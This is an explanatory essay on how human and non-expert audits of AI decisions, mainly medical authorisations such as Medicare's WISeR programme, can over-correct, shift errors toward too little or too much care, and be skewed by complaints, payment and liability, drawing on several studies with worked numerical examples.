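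An audit body can find out whether its reviewers are over-correcting, without knowing *e*, *s* or *f*, by having a domain expert rule on a random sample of the decisions they overturned. Those include all the mended and spoiled decisions. In the first column of the table, the reviewer overturned 150 decisions, of which 48 were mended, 90 were spoiled, and 12 went from one wrong answer to another. The expert would soon see that the reviewer spoiled more decisions than they mended, but would learn nothing about the 40 errors the reviewer missed, because the reviewer let those decisions stand.

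### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy can be badly misleading because it counts every mistake equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects less than 1% of people. A program that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but useless. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have the cancer, and a reviewer of this program finds five of them but wrongly flags 30 healthy people. Accuracy drops from 99.0% to 96.5%, but few people would call the review harmful.

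The formula can allow for this. If an AI error does harm *M* and a wrongful reversal does harm *R*, the review reduces total harm when *e* · *s* · *c* · *M* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *f* · *R*. The break-even value of *f* is then the old one multiplied by *M*/*R*. (This treats swapping one wrong answer for another as leaving the harm unchanged.)

Suppose again that too little treatment does twice as much harm as too much. If the AI's errors all give too little and the reviewer's wrongful reversals all give too much, *M*/*R* is 2, and with *e* at 10% the break-even *f* rises from 5.3% to 10.7%. The reviewer in the first column, who cut accuracy to 85.8%, now does slightly more good than harm, removing 96 units of harm and adding 90. If the AI's errors all give too much and the reviewer's all give too little, *M*/*R* is one half and the break-even *f* falls to 2.7%. The reviewer in the second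 column, who raised accuracy to 91.2%, then does more harm than good, removing 48 units of harm and adding 72.

It is hard to know how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated this ratio for radiologists, who stated how likely they thought an abnormality was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. From these answers, the researchers inferred that the radiologists treated a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, at the median. At that ratio, recommending follow-up makes sense whenever the chance of disease is above one in three.

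A reviewer who doesn't know how radiologists weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary scan could easily over-correct. They might reverse a follow-up recommendation for a finding with a 40% chance of being real, reasoning that the patient is probably healthy. The radiologist knew that and recommended follow-up anyway, because missing a disease is worse. But the relative weight of the two mistakes comes from how radiologists behave, and patients might weigh them differently.

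### What happens after a correction

The formula covers only the decision under review, but some AI systems make later decisions about the same person. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how a correction affects those later decisions in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed 300 cases to AI systems ranging from small medical models to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The cases were 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 heart patients from an American hospital database, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each checkpoint in a case, the AI saw only the results available by then and chose tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home, with no effect on real care.

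The researchers found the first serious error in a case, kept everything up to that point fixed, and had the same AI continue under four conditions: no correction, a bare message that its decision was not accepted and it should reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction written as prose. The structured correction described the problem, the right action, the reasons for it and acceptable next steps. Clinicians then rated how the AI continued after 150 of these errors, without knowing which feedback it had received.

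| Feedback to the AI | Original error gone at the next checkpoint | New, potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |
| Same correction in prose | 72.6% | About as often as after the structured correction, according to an AI judge |

The AI judge in the last row rated a larger set of errors. In the Chinese hospital's cases, it found new problems after 45.2% of prose corrections and 45.1% of structured ones. It labelled about twice as many decisions unsafe as the clinicians did, so its percentages are useful for comparing the two formats but are not comparable with the clinicians' percentages.

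Rejecting a decision without giving reasons worked about as well as saying nothing. This is a problem for a non-expert reviewer who can sense that a decision is wrong but can't say what the right one would be. On this evidence, sending the decision back to the AI without reasons would achieve almost nothing. Sending it back to a person might work better, since a person could look for the problem.

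Corrections with clinical content were worth making on the whole. Compared with bare rejection, the structured version removed the original error in 49 more cases per hundred and led to new problems in about 10 more (95% interval roughly 2 to 19). But an auditor who checked only whether the flagged error was gone would greatly overestimate how well the corrections worked. The AI fixed the error, made a decision that was at least defensible, and avoided a new unsafe problem over the next two checkpoints in only 39.6% of cases.

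Chen and colleagues think that corrections become outdated. A correction that suits Monday's test results stays in the AI's instructions on Tuesday, when it may not fit the new results. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection, which fits this explanation. By a rough calculation, though, such claims account for only a little over a third of the increase in new problems. Faulty corrections might explain some of the rest, but the clinicians judged that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own.

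An AI model, not an expert, drafted the corrections, and the clinicians rated 72% of them clinically valid. An AI judge had also picked out the 150 supposed errors, and the clinicians confirmed only 84. In many of the other cases, the correction may have targeted a defensible decision. The results were similar for the 84 confirmed errors alone, so this probably doesn't undermine the comparison, but it does show how easily an audit can correct decisions that aren't wrong. In a separate pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 supposed errors, and their agreement on whether each was an error was only 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

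The study also shows that *e* depends heavily on what an auditor counts as an error. In the Chinese hospital's cases, the AI systems reached an acceptable final diagnosis 78.6% of the time, so an auditor who checked only final diagnoses would put the error rate at about 21%. But 55.2% of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision along the way. Counting those runs as errors too raises the rate to about 65%, which gives a competent reviewer far more to correct.

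### What a reviewer may know that the AI does not

The usual argument for human review is that people know things that are missing from the AI's data. In-Mind argues similarly that removing people altogether would limit performance to what the AI can achieve alone. A reviewer with useful extra information could improve the AI's decisions even if the reviewer is less accurate than the AI overall.

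Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history (such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results), an AI system's estimates of how likely each abnormality was, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for judging everyone's answers.

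The radiologists had useful information beyond the AI's estimates. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. Among patients with similar AI probabilities, the radiologists gave higher probabilities to those who had the abnormality than to those who didn't. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its estimates and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

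The radiologists didn't achieve that gain themselves. When they saw the AI's estimates, their answers moved about 18% closer to those estimates but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the estimates improved accuracy when they strongly indicated that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain. It also reduced accuracy when a radiologist had been confident, without the AI, that nothing was there.

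To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and the reader would count only what the AI's estimate adds to what they have already seen. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. An AI result that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten would therefore have multiplied them by only about 1.8. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

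The AI made some answers worse because readers treated its estimate as independent evidence, when it came from the same X-ray they were reading. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI, working from the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual rate of the disease, a reader who treats it as fresh evidence will raise their estimate, when they should probably lower it. The radiologists did something like this. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own estimates on average, while an ideal reader's would have fallen. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but that mistake cannot explain the harm by itself. A reader who makes only that mistake provably does at least as well with the AI as without it, because they move in the right direction but not far enough.

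Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, and few to a radiologist who uses the AI's help. This is a problem for external audit, because the file usually includes the AI's answer and a non-expert can't form a view of the case without it.

The experiment may overstate how much extra information a reviewer has today. Current AI systems can read clinical notes as well as images, so they might already have the history that helped the radiologists. An external auditor usually works from the same file as the AI, and may have no extra information unless they talk to the patient or the doctor. The experiment also measured accuracy against specialists' opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses, although the main results held under several other standards.

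ExpertTest, described in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, 2023), can detect whether people are using information that an algorithm lacks. For each past case, it needs the data available to the algorithm, the expert's prediction and the actual outcome. The test compares cases with identical or nearly identical data. Suppose two patients look the same on the record, but only one turned out to need a hospital bed. No algorithm that relied on the record could tell them apart. If doctors picked the right patient in such pairs more often than chance, they must have been using something else, perhaps a conversation with the patient.

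Alur and his co-authors applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals often use a standard risk measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, to assess such patients. Admitting patients by score alone would have worked slightly better than the physicians' decisions. It would have sent home many more patients who didn't need a hospital bed, while missing about as few who did. Yet the physicians could reliably distinguish between patients with the same score, which means they had information that the score lacked. Letting them overrule the score whenever they liked might therefore reduce accuracy, but finding a way to add their information to the score might improve it.

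Even if a reviewer passes the test, another AI might be able to learn what the reviewer knows. A risk score reduces a patient's record to one number, and an algorithm that used more of the record might pick up some of what the physicians noticed. Alur also warns that the method doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, as hospital admission can.

Failing ExpertTest also doesn't prove that a reviewer is useless. In the hypothetical injection case, a reviewer who noticed the overlooked function score would get the patient her injection without using any outside information, so ExpertTest could miss the reviewer's skill.

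### Making one group worse off to close a gap

A gap between groups can easily lead reviewers to over-correct a whole AI system. A non-expert can calculate approval rates for men and women, or for two regions, without knowing any medicine, and a large gap looks like an obvious thing to fix.

Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that operators can close a gap between groups by "levelling down", which means making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose an AI system approves injections for 90% of the patients who need one in the north of a country and 75% in the south. The operator could close the gap by improving the system for the south, or by making the criteria stricter in the north until the system approves only 75% there too. An auditor who measured only the gap would record either change as a complete success, but the stricter criteria would deny injections to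 150 more of every 1,000 patients who need one in the north and help nobody in the south.

Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. Methods for making AI systems fairer usually equalise one measure across groups while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. Unless a further condition rules it out, a method can meet that goal by worsening the results for one group, and in practice methods often combine this with some improvement for the other group. The definition of levelling down excludes real trade-offs. For example, if a clinic has a fixed number of appointments and moves some from the north to the south, the north's loss is what makes the south's gain possible.

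Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down is rarely justified in practice, though they take seriously the possible egalitarian reply that equality has value in itself, even when it helps nobody directly. In medicine and similar fields, a less accurate system hurts people for no good reason. They also argue that levelling down shows too little concern for the people affected, can stigmatise them, and misses a chance to help the group that was doing badly, which was the original aim. Most theories of distributive justice, including many that value equality, give weight to how well off people are as well as to the gaps between them.

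Their alternative is to set a minimum rate that the system must reach for every group. With a minimum of 85%, the operator in the example would have to raise the south's rate by ten points but could leave the north's unchanged. This would probably have a downside, because a system that approves more of the injections people need usually approves more needless ones too. Justifying a minimum of 85% rather than 80% or 95% also takes domain expertise.

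Recognising levelling down also takes medical expertise. If the north has a higher approval rate because its doctors request many unnecessary injections, stricter criteria there could improve care. If patients in the north have worse backs, the same change would deprive them of treatment. The approval rates could be identical in both situations, so an auditor who can only count approvals couldn't tell them apart.

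## Why can an audit lead to too little care, or too much?

An audit tends to increase whichever error the auditor isn't looking for. Looking for needless treatment will probably leave some people with too little care, while looking for wrongful refusals will probably leave some with too much. This can happen even when a careful auditor catches most of the errors they look for.

### Reading only the approvals

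Suppose 1,000 patients ask for a service and 300 of them need it. An AI system approves 280 of those 300, and also approves 50 patients who don't need it. An auditor worried about waste reads only the 330 approvals. She reverses 40 of the 50 needless approvals and 28 of the 280 needed ones. She has corrected 80% of the errors she reviewed and wrongly reversed 10% of the correct decisions. The last column of the table shows what would happen if an equally skilled auditor read only the refusals.

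| | No audit | Approvals audited | Refusals audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed care refused | 20 | 48 | 4 |
| Unneeded care approved | 50 | 10 | 115 |
| All errors | 70 | 58 | 119 |

The auditor of approvals will report a large fall in unneeded care, and she will overstate it, since she believes that all 68 of her reversals stopped unneeded care. She won't know or report that the number of patients refused care they needed has more than doubled. Even if she made no mistakes, the 20 patients whom the AI system wrongly refused would still go without care, because she reviews only approvals.

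The audit raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.2%. It spared 40 people a needless service but took away a needed one from 28 others. If going without needed care is more than about 1.4 times (40 divided by 28) as bad as getting needless care, the audit did more harm than good.

The auditor who reviews refusals does worse in this example because only 20 of the 670 refusals are wrong, which leaves 650 correct ones that she could overturn by mistake. Having one auditor review every decision and overturn those that look wrong wouldn't solve the problem either. With the same skill, she would leave 32 needed services refused and 75 unneeded ones approved, a total of 107 errors.

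It would be better for a domain expert to judge a random sample of refusals, to measure the error rate rather than to overturn decisions. About 3 in 100 refusals are wrong before the audit of approvals, and 6 or 7 in 100 are wrong afterwards. The expert would need to read a few hundred files to be confident that the rise wasn't due to chance.

### Care that never happened

Auditors work from records, and care that patients received leaves far more records than care they didn't receive. An injection produces a procedure note, a date and a bill. A refused injection produces a refusal letter, and one that the doctor never requested may produce no record. An auditor can therefore estimate what share of the injections were unnecessary by having an expert read the notes. To estimate what share of needed injections never happened, the auditor would first have to find the people who needed one. The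 example assumes there are 300 of these people, but real files don't contain that number.

Thin paperwork causes a related mistake. A reviewer who can't judge whether a patient needs treatment may assume it was unnecessary if the file doesn't prove the need for it. Suppose the file is thin for 60% of the needless approvals and only 20% of the needed ones, so that thin paperwork is a real warning sign. If the auditor reverses every approval with a thin file, she reverses 30 of the 50 needless ones and 56 of the 280 needed ones. Almost two-thirds of the people she turns down needed the service, because needed approvals far outnumber needless ones.

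A specialist would know which omissions in the paperwork matter and which are just the result of haste. A non-expert could ask the doctor for the missing documents instead of ruling without them, but the patient would have to wait. Relying on paperwork can also lead to too much care, because a clinic that has learned which phrases satisfy a reviewer can get needless injections approved.

### Who complains

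Many investigations begin with a complaint, and people usually complain about being refused something. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, analysed officials who allocate something that people want whether or not they should have it, such as a visa or approval for a medical procedure. Somebody who gets it by mistake has no reason to complain. If managers rely on complaints to find errors, officials have a reason to approve bad claims to avoid complaints.

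In the model, the official has evidence about a claim that is right with probability *q*. The claimant knows the truth, and the manager can learn it only through a costly investigation. The official pays a penalty if an investigation shows that she was wrong. Now suppose that her evidence goes against the claimant. If she refuses, there is a 1 − *q* chance that she is wrong, and then the claimant complains. If she approves, there is a *q* chance that she is wrong, but nobody complains. She is therefore willing to refuse only if

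(1 − *q*) · (share of complaints investigated) ≤ *q* · (share of uncontested approvals investigated)

If *q* is 0.8 and the manager investigates every complaint, the manager must also investigate at least a quarter of the approvals that nobody contested. If the manager investigates only 5% of them, a decision-maker who thinks a claim is probably bad has a 20% risk of a penalty if she refuses it and a 4% risk if she approves it, so she approves it.

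Prendergast uses this to explain familiar complaints about bureaucracies. Managers may ignore some legitimate complaints, investigate more uncontested cases than would otherwise be worthwhile, or let officials delay until they are surer of their decisions. All of these make an honest refusal less risky for the official, but they also bias oversight against claimants. In one version of the model, the organisation investigates more cases but corrects fewer mistakes.

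The people who set an AI system's thresholds and sign its refusals have careers to protect, though the system itself does not. If they hear only about refusals, they may loosen the threshold for everyone. An external audit that takes its cases from complaints has the same bias and resembles the audit of refusals in the table.

Complaints can still be useful to auditors. Prendergast (2002) argued that feedback from consumers improves decisions when they want the same outcome as the overseer, and can make decisions worse when they don't. For example, a patient who wants only treatment that will work is a more useful informant than one who wants an injection whether or not it will work.

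Prendergast's 2003 model also assumes that claimants know whether they qualify, and patients often don't. Economists call medical treatment a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines this as a good where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. The consumer may not be able to tell even afterwards, because back pain that fades after an injection might have faded anyway. Sutter (2023) describes three ways sellers can exploit this advantage: providing too much, providing too little, and charging for more than they provided.

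Complaints are therefore also a poor guide to whether patients are getting too little care. A patient who needed the injection may believe the refusal letter and say nothing, while one who didn't need it may complain.

The same seller can also provide too much to some customers and too little to others. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that a dishonest expert may sell an expensive treatment for a minor problem and a cheap, inadequate one for a serious problem. Customers readily accept the cheap treatment, and when it fails, they often return to the same expert because finding a new one takes effort. An auditor looking for waste might mistake the cheap treatment for thrift. To notice the pattern, the auditor would have to follow the customer over several visits and know which treatment the problem required.

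### Changing conduct before the audit

People who expect an audit may change their behavior before it begins. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's research on the Los Angeles Police Department, which tightened its oversight of officers in 1998. The department had typically investigated 50% to 70% of complaints but began investigating all of them. It also made complaining easier, and complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. Firings for wrongdoing rose from an average of 13 officers a year to 55 in 1998 and 44 in 1999.

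Officers seem to have responded by avoiding trouble. Narcotics arrests halved between 1998 and 2001, and Prendergast describes a habit of "drive and wave", in which officers passed through poor neighbourhoods without getting out of the car. Shootings involving officers fell by 45% in 1998, which may well have been an improvement. But gang violence, which had been falling for years, rose between 1999 and 2001.

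This is a before-and-after comparison in one city, so other causes may have contributed. The fall in arrests is also hard to interpret because some of the missing arrests would have been wrongful, which the reform was meant to prevent. An arrest count doesn't distinguish those from arrests that officers should have made, just as the fall in services under Medicare's AI programme doesn't measure how much of the lost care was needed.

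Doctors can respond to audits similarly. A doctor who expects a refusal and an hour of paperwork may stop requesting the injection. The record then shows no refusal, and the AI system's error rate may even look better because it never receives the requests it would have wrongly refused.

Auditing for fairness can have this effect too. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*, model a doctor who can consult an AI system that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients. She is liable if she follows wrong advice from the AI for one of those patients. Suppose she is 60% sure which of two treatments is right for such a patient, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI raises the patient's chance of getting the right treatment by 20 percentage points, but gives her a 20% chance of liability. Ignoring any fee or cost for using the AI, she will stop consulting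 it for that patient if she weighs the liability more heavily than the benefit of the right treatment. She faces no such liability for an advantaged patient, so she still consults it.

In this model, a rule meant to protect disadvantaged patients can deprive them of useful advice. Heavier liability may reverse this effect by pushing the AI company to improve accuracy for those patients. Requiring equal accuracy can still hurt both groups, because the company may lower accuracy considerably for advantaged patients and raise it only a little for the others. Luan and colleagues present no data, only theory, so it is unclear how often any of this happens.

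### What the money rewards

Payment can bias an auditor even if nobody tells them which errors to look for. Suppose the auditor of approvals in the example earns 10% of whatever the payer saves, and each service costs $1,000. She earns $6,800 from her 68 reversals, including $2,800 from the 28 that are mistakes. If she took more care and avoided those mistakes, her pay would fall to $4,000.

The payer could have a domain expert check a random tenth of the reviewer's reversals, and could fine her for each wrongful one the expert finds. Each fine would have to exceed $1,000 for wrongful reversals to lose her money on average. Without such checks, she earns the most by reversing as many approvals as she can.

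Experiments on credence goods suggest that consequences for sellers matter more than transparency. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants trade in a laboratory market. In theory, the market should work well if either sellers are liable for treatment that fails to solve the problem or buyers can verify which treatment they received. In the experiment, liability was crucial, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. An audit that only confirms that a clinic delivered the treatment it billed for is a form of verification, so it may do little to ensure that patients get the treatment they need.

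Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, tested payment more directly with 120 medical students in Wuhan. Each student answered 20 questions from a bank for China's medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was right. The students knew this but could choose two drugs, which the researchers counted as overuse. The answers also determined a donation to a charity for children with cancer, which stood in for the patient's benefit.

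Forty students earned a flat 3 yuan per question. Another forty earned 2 yuan for choosing one drug and 4 for choosing two, whether or not they were right. The remaining forty earned 6 yuan for choosing only the right drug, 4.5 for the right drug plus a wrong one, 1.5 for a single wrong drug and nothing for two wrong ones. After answering each question, the students saw advice from ChatGPT 4.0, which was right about 74% of the time, and could then change their answer.

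| Payment | Chose two drugs, before and after AI advice | Missed the right drug, before and after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 24.3%, then 16.0% | 43.7%, then 22.7% |
| Per drug | 58.1%, then 42.9% | 32.7%, then 17.5% |
| Penalties | 26.0%, then 9.8% | 33.9%, then 22.5% |

Paying per drug more than doubled overuse. Before the AI advice, penalties prevented overuse no better than flat pay did, but with the advice, penalties worked best. Even students who earned nothing extra for a second drug chose two about a quarter of the time, probably to be safe when they were unsure.

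Wang and colleagues did not measure undertreatment, because the students had to choose at least one drug and so could not leave a patient untreated. The closest substitute is how often students missed the right drug, which penalties did not obviously increase. Students who faced penalties missed it less often than those on flat pay before seeing the advice, and equally often afterwards. The penalty group was also about a year further into their studies, which may explain some of the early difference.

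Penalties may have involved a trade-off. After the AI advice, students facing penalties chose a second drug 33 fewer times per 100 questions than students paid per drug, but missed the right drug 5 more times. Using the values the researchers gave to right and wrong drugs, patients still did better under penalties (6.46 yuan per question against 6.09). If a needless drug did no harm, they would have done slightly better under payment per drug (7.30 against 7.10).

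The penalties also differed from those of a typical crackdown on waste. A student lost 1.5 yuan for adding a wrong drug to the right one, but 4.5 for choosing only a wrong drug. Students therefore still came out ahead, on average, by adding a second drug if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being the right one. An auditor who penalises only excess removes that incentive, so the experiment is little evidence that one-sided audits are safe. The participants were also students answering exam questions, and practising doctors with real patients may respond differently.

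### Aiming the audit at the suspected error

Some auditors can learn only a little about an AI system, because it is too complex to describe in full or because its owner keeps it secret. They have to choose what to examine. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this choice with a model of a lender and a regulator. The lender builds a complex credit-scoring system, and the regulator has a different goal for it, such as a smaller gap in scores between ethnic groups. The regulator sees only a simple description of the system, a linear regression of its scores on a few facts about each borrower. It can dictate the weight of each fact in this description. The lender complies but otherwise designs the system as it likes.

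The regulator could instead demand a system so simple that the description captures all of it. This gives the regulator full control, but the lender has to discard most of its information and predicts repayment less accurately. Blattner and colleagues show that, with squared errors and linear descriptions, allowing a complex system is better for the regulator exactly when

unexplained part of the disagreement < unexplained part of the regulator's ideal system

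The disagreement is the difference between the scores the lender and the regulator would each like to give. The unexplained part is the average squared error left after a regression on the few chosen facts. If the two sides disagree about only one or two facts, a short description captures nearly all of the disagreement, but it would describe the regulator's ideal system badly if that system used hundreds of facts. Demanding full simplicity makes sense only if the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or if a simple system would be almost as good.

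When the concern is a difference between groups, the best facts to examine are those that best predict a person's group, even if they are poor predictors of job performance or repayment. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager's system scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their CV. A general-purpose explanation tool would report on degrees if they account for more of the variation in scores. But if the employer suspects bias between men and women, and gaps are more common in one sex, controlling the weight on degrees doesn't address the likely source of bias.

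Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files from people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's system used 518 variables, and the regulator's description used five. The system approved anyone whose estimated chance of repayment was at least 85%. The approval gap in the table is how much more often it approved non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

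| System | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general-purpose tool | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted tool | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, designed by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, designed by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted tool nearly eliminated the gap, and the resulting system still predicted repayment better than either simple system. Compared with the general-purpose tool, the targeted tool reduced accuracy very little.

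In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the system would predict repayment in a bad economy. The targeted tool reduced the error in a bad economy from 0.178 to 0.156, but raised it in a good economy from 0.093 to 0.125. The paper presents the constrained complex systems as better for both sides than any simple one, but its figures for this test don't quite support that. The lender places 80% of the weight on a good economy, so its weighted error would be 0.131 under the targeted tool, compared with 0.123 with its own simple system.

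The credit files were real, but the researchers simulated the wishes of both the lender and the regulator, and inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. A gap near zero also doesn't show who gained, so the gap could have narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse.

A bigger difficulty for a non-expert auditor is that a targeted tool works only if the auditor suspects the right problem. The auditor of approvals in the opening example had aimed her audit narrowly at waste. To avoid a one-sided audit of medical decisions, she would need one tool for needless approvals and another for wrongful refusals. Choosing what each should examine takes domain expertise. A layperson auditing refused spinal injections probably wouldn't think to ask how much weight the AI system gives to function scores. Even a well-chosen target covers only part of the system, and one trained to satisfy a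 scoring sheet may still do badly on whatever the sheet leaves out.

### The fear of overruling a correct AI

Fear of blame can also lead to too much care. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with an AI system. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the images once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read them twice.

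A radiologist who knows about such judgments has a reason to follow up anything an AI system flags. Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights that make a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm. With those weights, follow-up is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above one in three. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed disease feel nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to one in ten.

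If the AI flags 100 findings that each have a 20% chance of being real, the radiologist would previously have dismissed them all and now follows up every one. This catches 20 real cases but leads to 80 needless follow-ups. The radiologist originally weighted a missed disease twice as heavily as a false alarm, so the 80 false alarms outweigh the 20 missed diseases, and the fear has led to too much care.

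An audit pressures clinicians to agree with the AI, whether that means doing more or doing less. If the AI reports nothing, a radiologist who fears the audit may dismiss a shadow they would otherwise have checked. Too much care is more likely when the AI flags findings generously and when patients rarely sue over needless scans.

The jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had read the images twice, but most still found a breach. Hospitals might adopt double reading mainly as legal protection. It could also catch errors, particularly if the radiologist does one reading before seeing the AI's answer, but it takes time away from other patients.

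The experiment is evidence about what jurors think, but it doesn't show how radiologists respond. A finding of breach alone also doesn't make a doctor liable, because the patient must usually show that the breach caused harm. Some doctors might avoid the AI system altogether because of the legal risk, as the doctor in the model by Luan and colleagues does for some patients.

External auditors could add to clinicians' fear of overriding an AI system. When a clinician wrongly overrides the system, the file shows a disagreement that a non-expert can find without knowing any medicine. The file shows no disagreement if the clinician instead follows the system's advice and orders a needless scan. If auditors mostly report wrongful overrides, clinicians will learn that it is safer to agree with the AI, even when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

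## What happened when Medicare put AI and clinician reviewers between doctors and patients?

Patients received fewer of the treatments under review, but nobody yet knows how many of the patients needed them. Since January 2026, technology companies in six American states have used AI to screen doctors' requests for certain Medicare services under a pilot programme called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The invented patient's injection was refused under WISeR's rules.

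Clinicians confirm WISeR's refusals. They work for the companies whose AI they check, and they are non-expert reviewers only if they lack the specialty that a case needs. WISeR is therefore indirect evidence about external audit by non-experts, but it involves real patients, deadlines and money, which most of the experiments lacked.

### From request to appeal

WISeR will run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company responsible for each state. By CBS News' count, it covers 13 kinds of treatment, including epidural steroid injections, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. It excludes emergencies and treatments where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk.

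Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) presents these as two options, but neither avoids a review, and a doctor who treats first may go unpaid. A request for approval in advance goes through these steps, according to CMS:

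1. The doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims.
2. The company's software compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules.
3. Before the company refuses a request on coverage grounds, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm the refusal. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
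4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. CMS calls this conversation a peer-to-peer review.
5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim.
6. The doctor or the patient can then appeal against the denied claim.

People can appeal only after a claim is denied, and the doctor can't file a claim until after giving the treatment. Before treating the patient, the doctor must warn her in writing that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill may forgo the treatment and so never reach the contractor that hears appeals, the closest thing to an outside reviewer of her case.

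CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets companies approve a request using AI alone and requires a clinician's review only for refusals. The clinicians auditing the AI may therefore never see needless approvals, although CMS's own audits of the companies could also examine approvals.

CMS planned to let doctors skip the process from July 2026 if they submit at least ten requests and have at least 90% of them approved. The company can then demand no more than ten sets of records a year from an exempt doctor, though it may also check on them in other ways.

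### Who confirms a refusal

CMS's documents differ in how they describe the clinician who confirms a refusal. In the request for applications, CMS said its agreements with the companies might, for example, require "relevant clinical expertise for the selected items and services". It gave the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy.

Later descriptions are less demanding. One answer in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in January 2026, calls for a clinician with relevant expertise, while another calls only for an "appropriately licensed" one. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also uses the weaker wording. The participant guide requires specialty expertise only for peer-to-peer calls.

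An American medical licence isn't limited to one specialty, so a urologist and a pain specialist could both be "appropriately licensed". Each company's agreement with CMS could set a stricter standard, and it overrides the participant guide if the two conflict. But nothing in these four documents requires a pain specialist to confirm the first refusal of a spinal injection. The invented patient might not get a specialist's opinion unless her doctor resubmitted the request and asked for a call.

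Even on that call, the specialist would have limited discretion, because CMS tells reviewers to prioritize Medicare's coverage rules and documentation requirements, and to consult guidelines consistent with those of specialty societies only if something is still unclear. This wouldn't count against the hypothetical patient, whose function score already met the rules.

### What a refusal pays

The companies earn nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays them a share of what the treatment would probably have cost:

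payment = 25% · benchmark · (1 − discount) · quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending on the treatment in the area. It includes most other services billed for the same day but excludes the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors in the state rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount keeps the companies from being paid for savings that would have happened without them. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores for accuracy, speed and other measures.

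If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 3%, a company earns $242.50 for a refusal if it has a good quality score and $218.25 if it has the worst possible score. CMS pays only once for a series of refusals, however often the doctor resubmits the request. It pays nothing if the company approves a resubmission within 120 days, and it takes the money back after a successful appeal.

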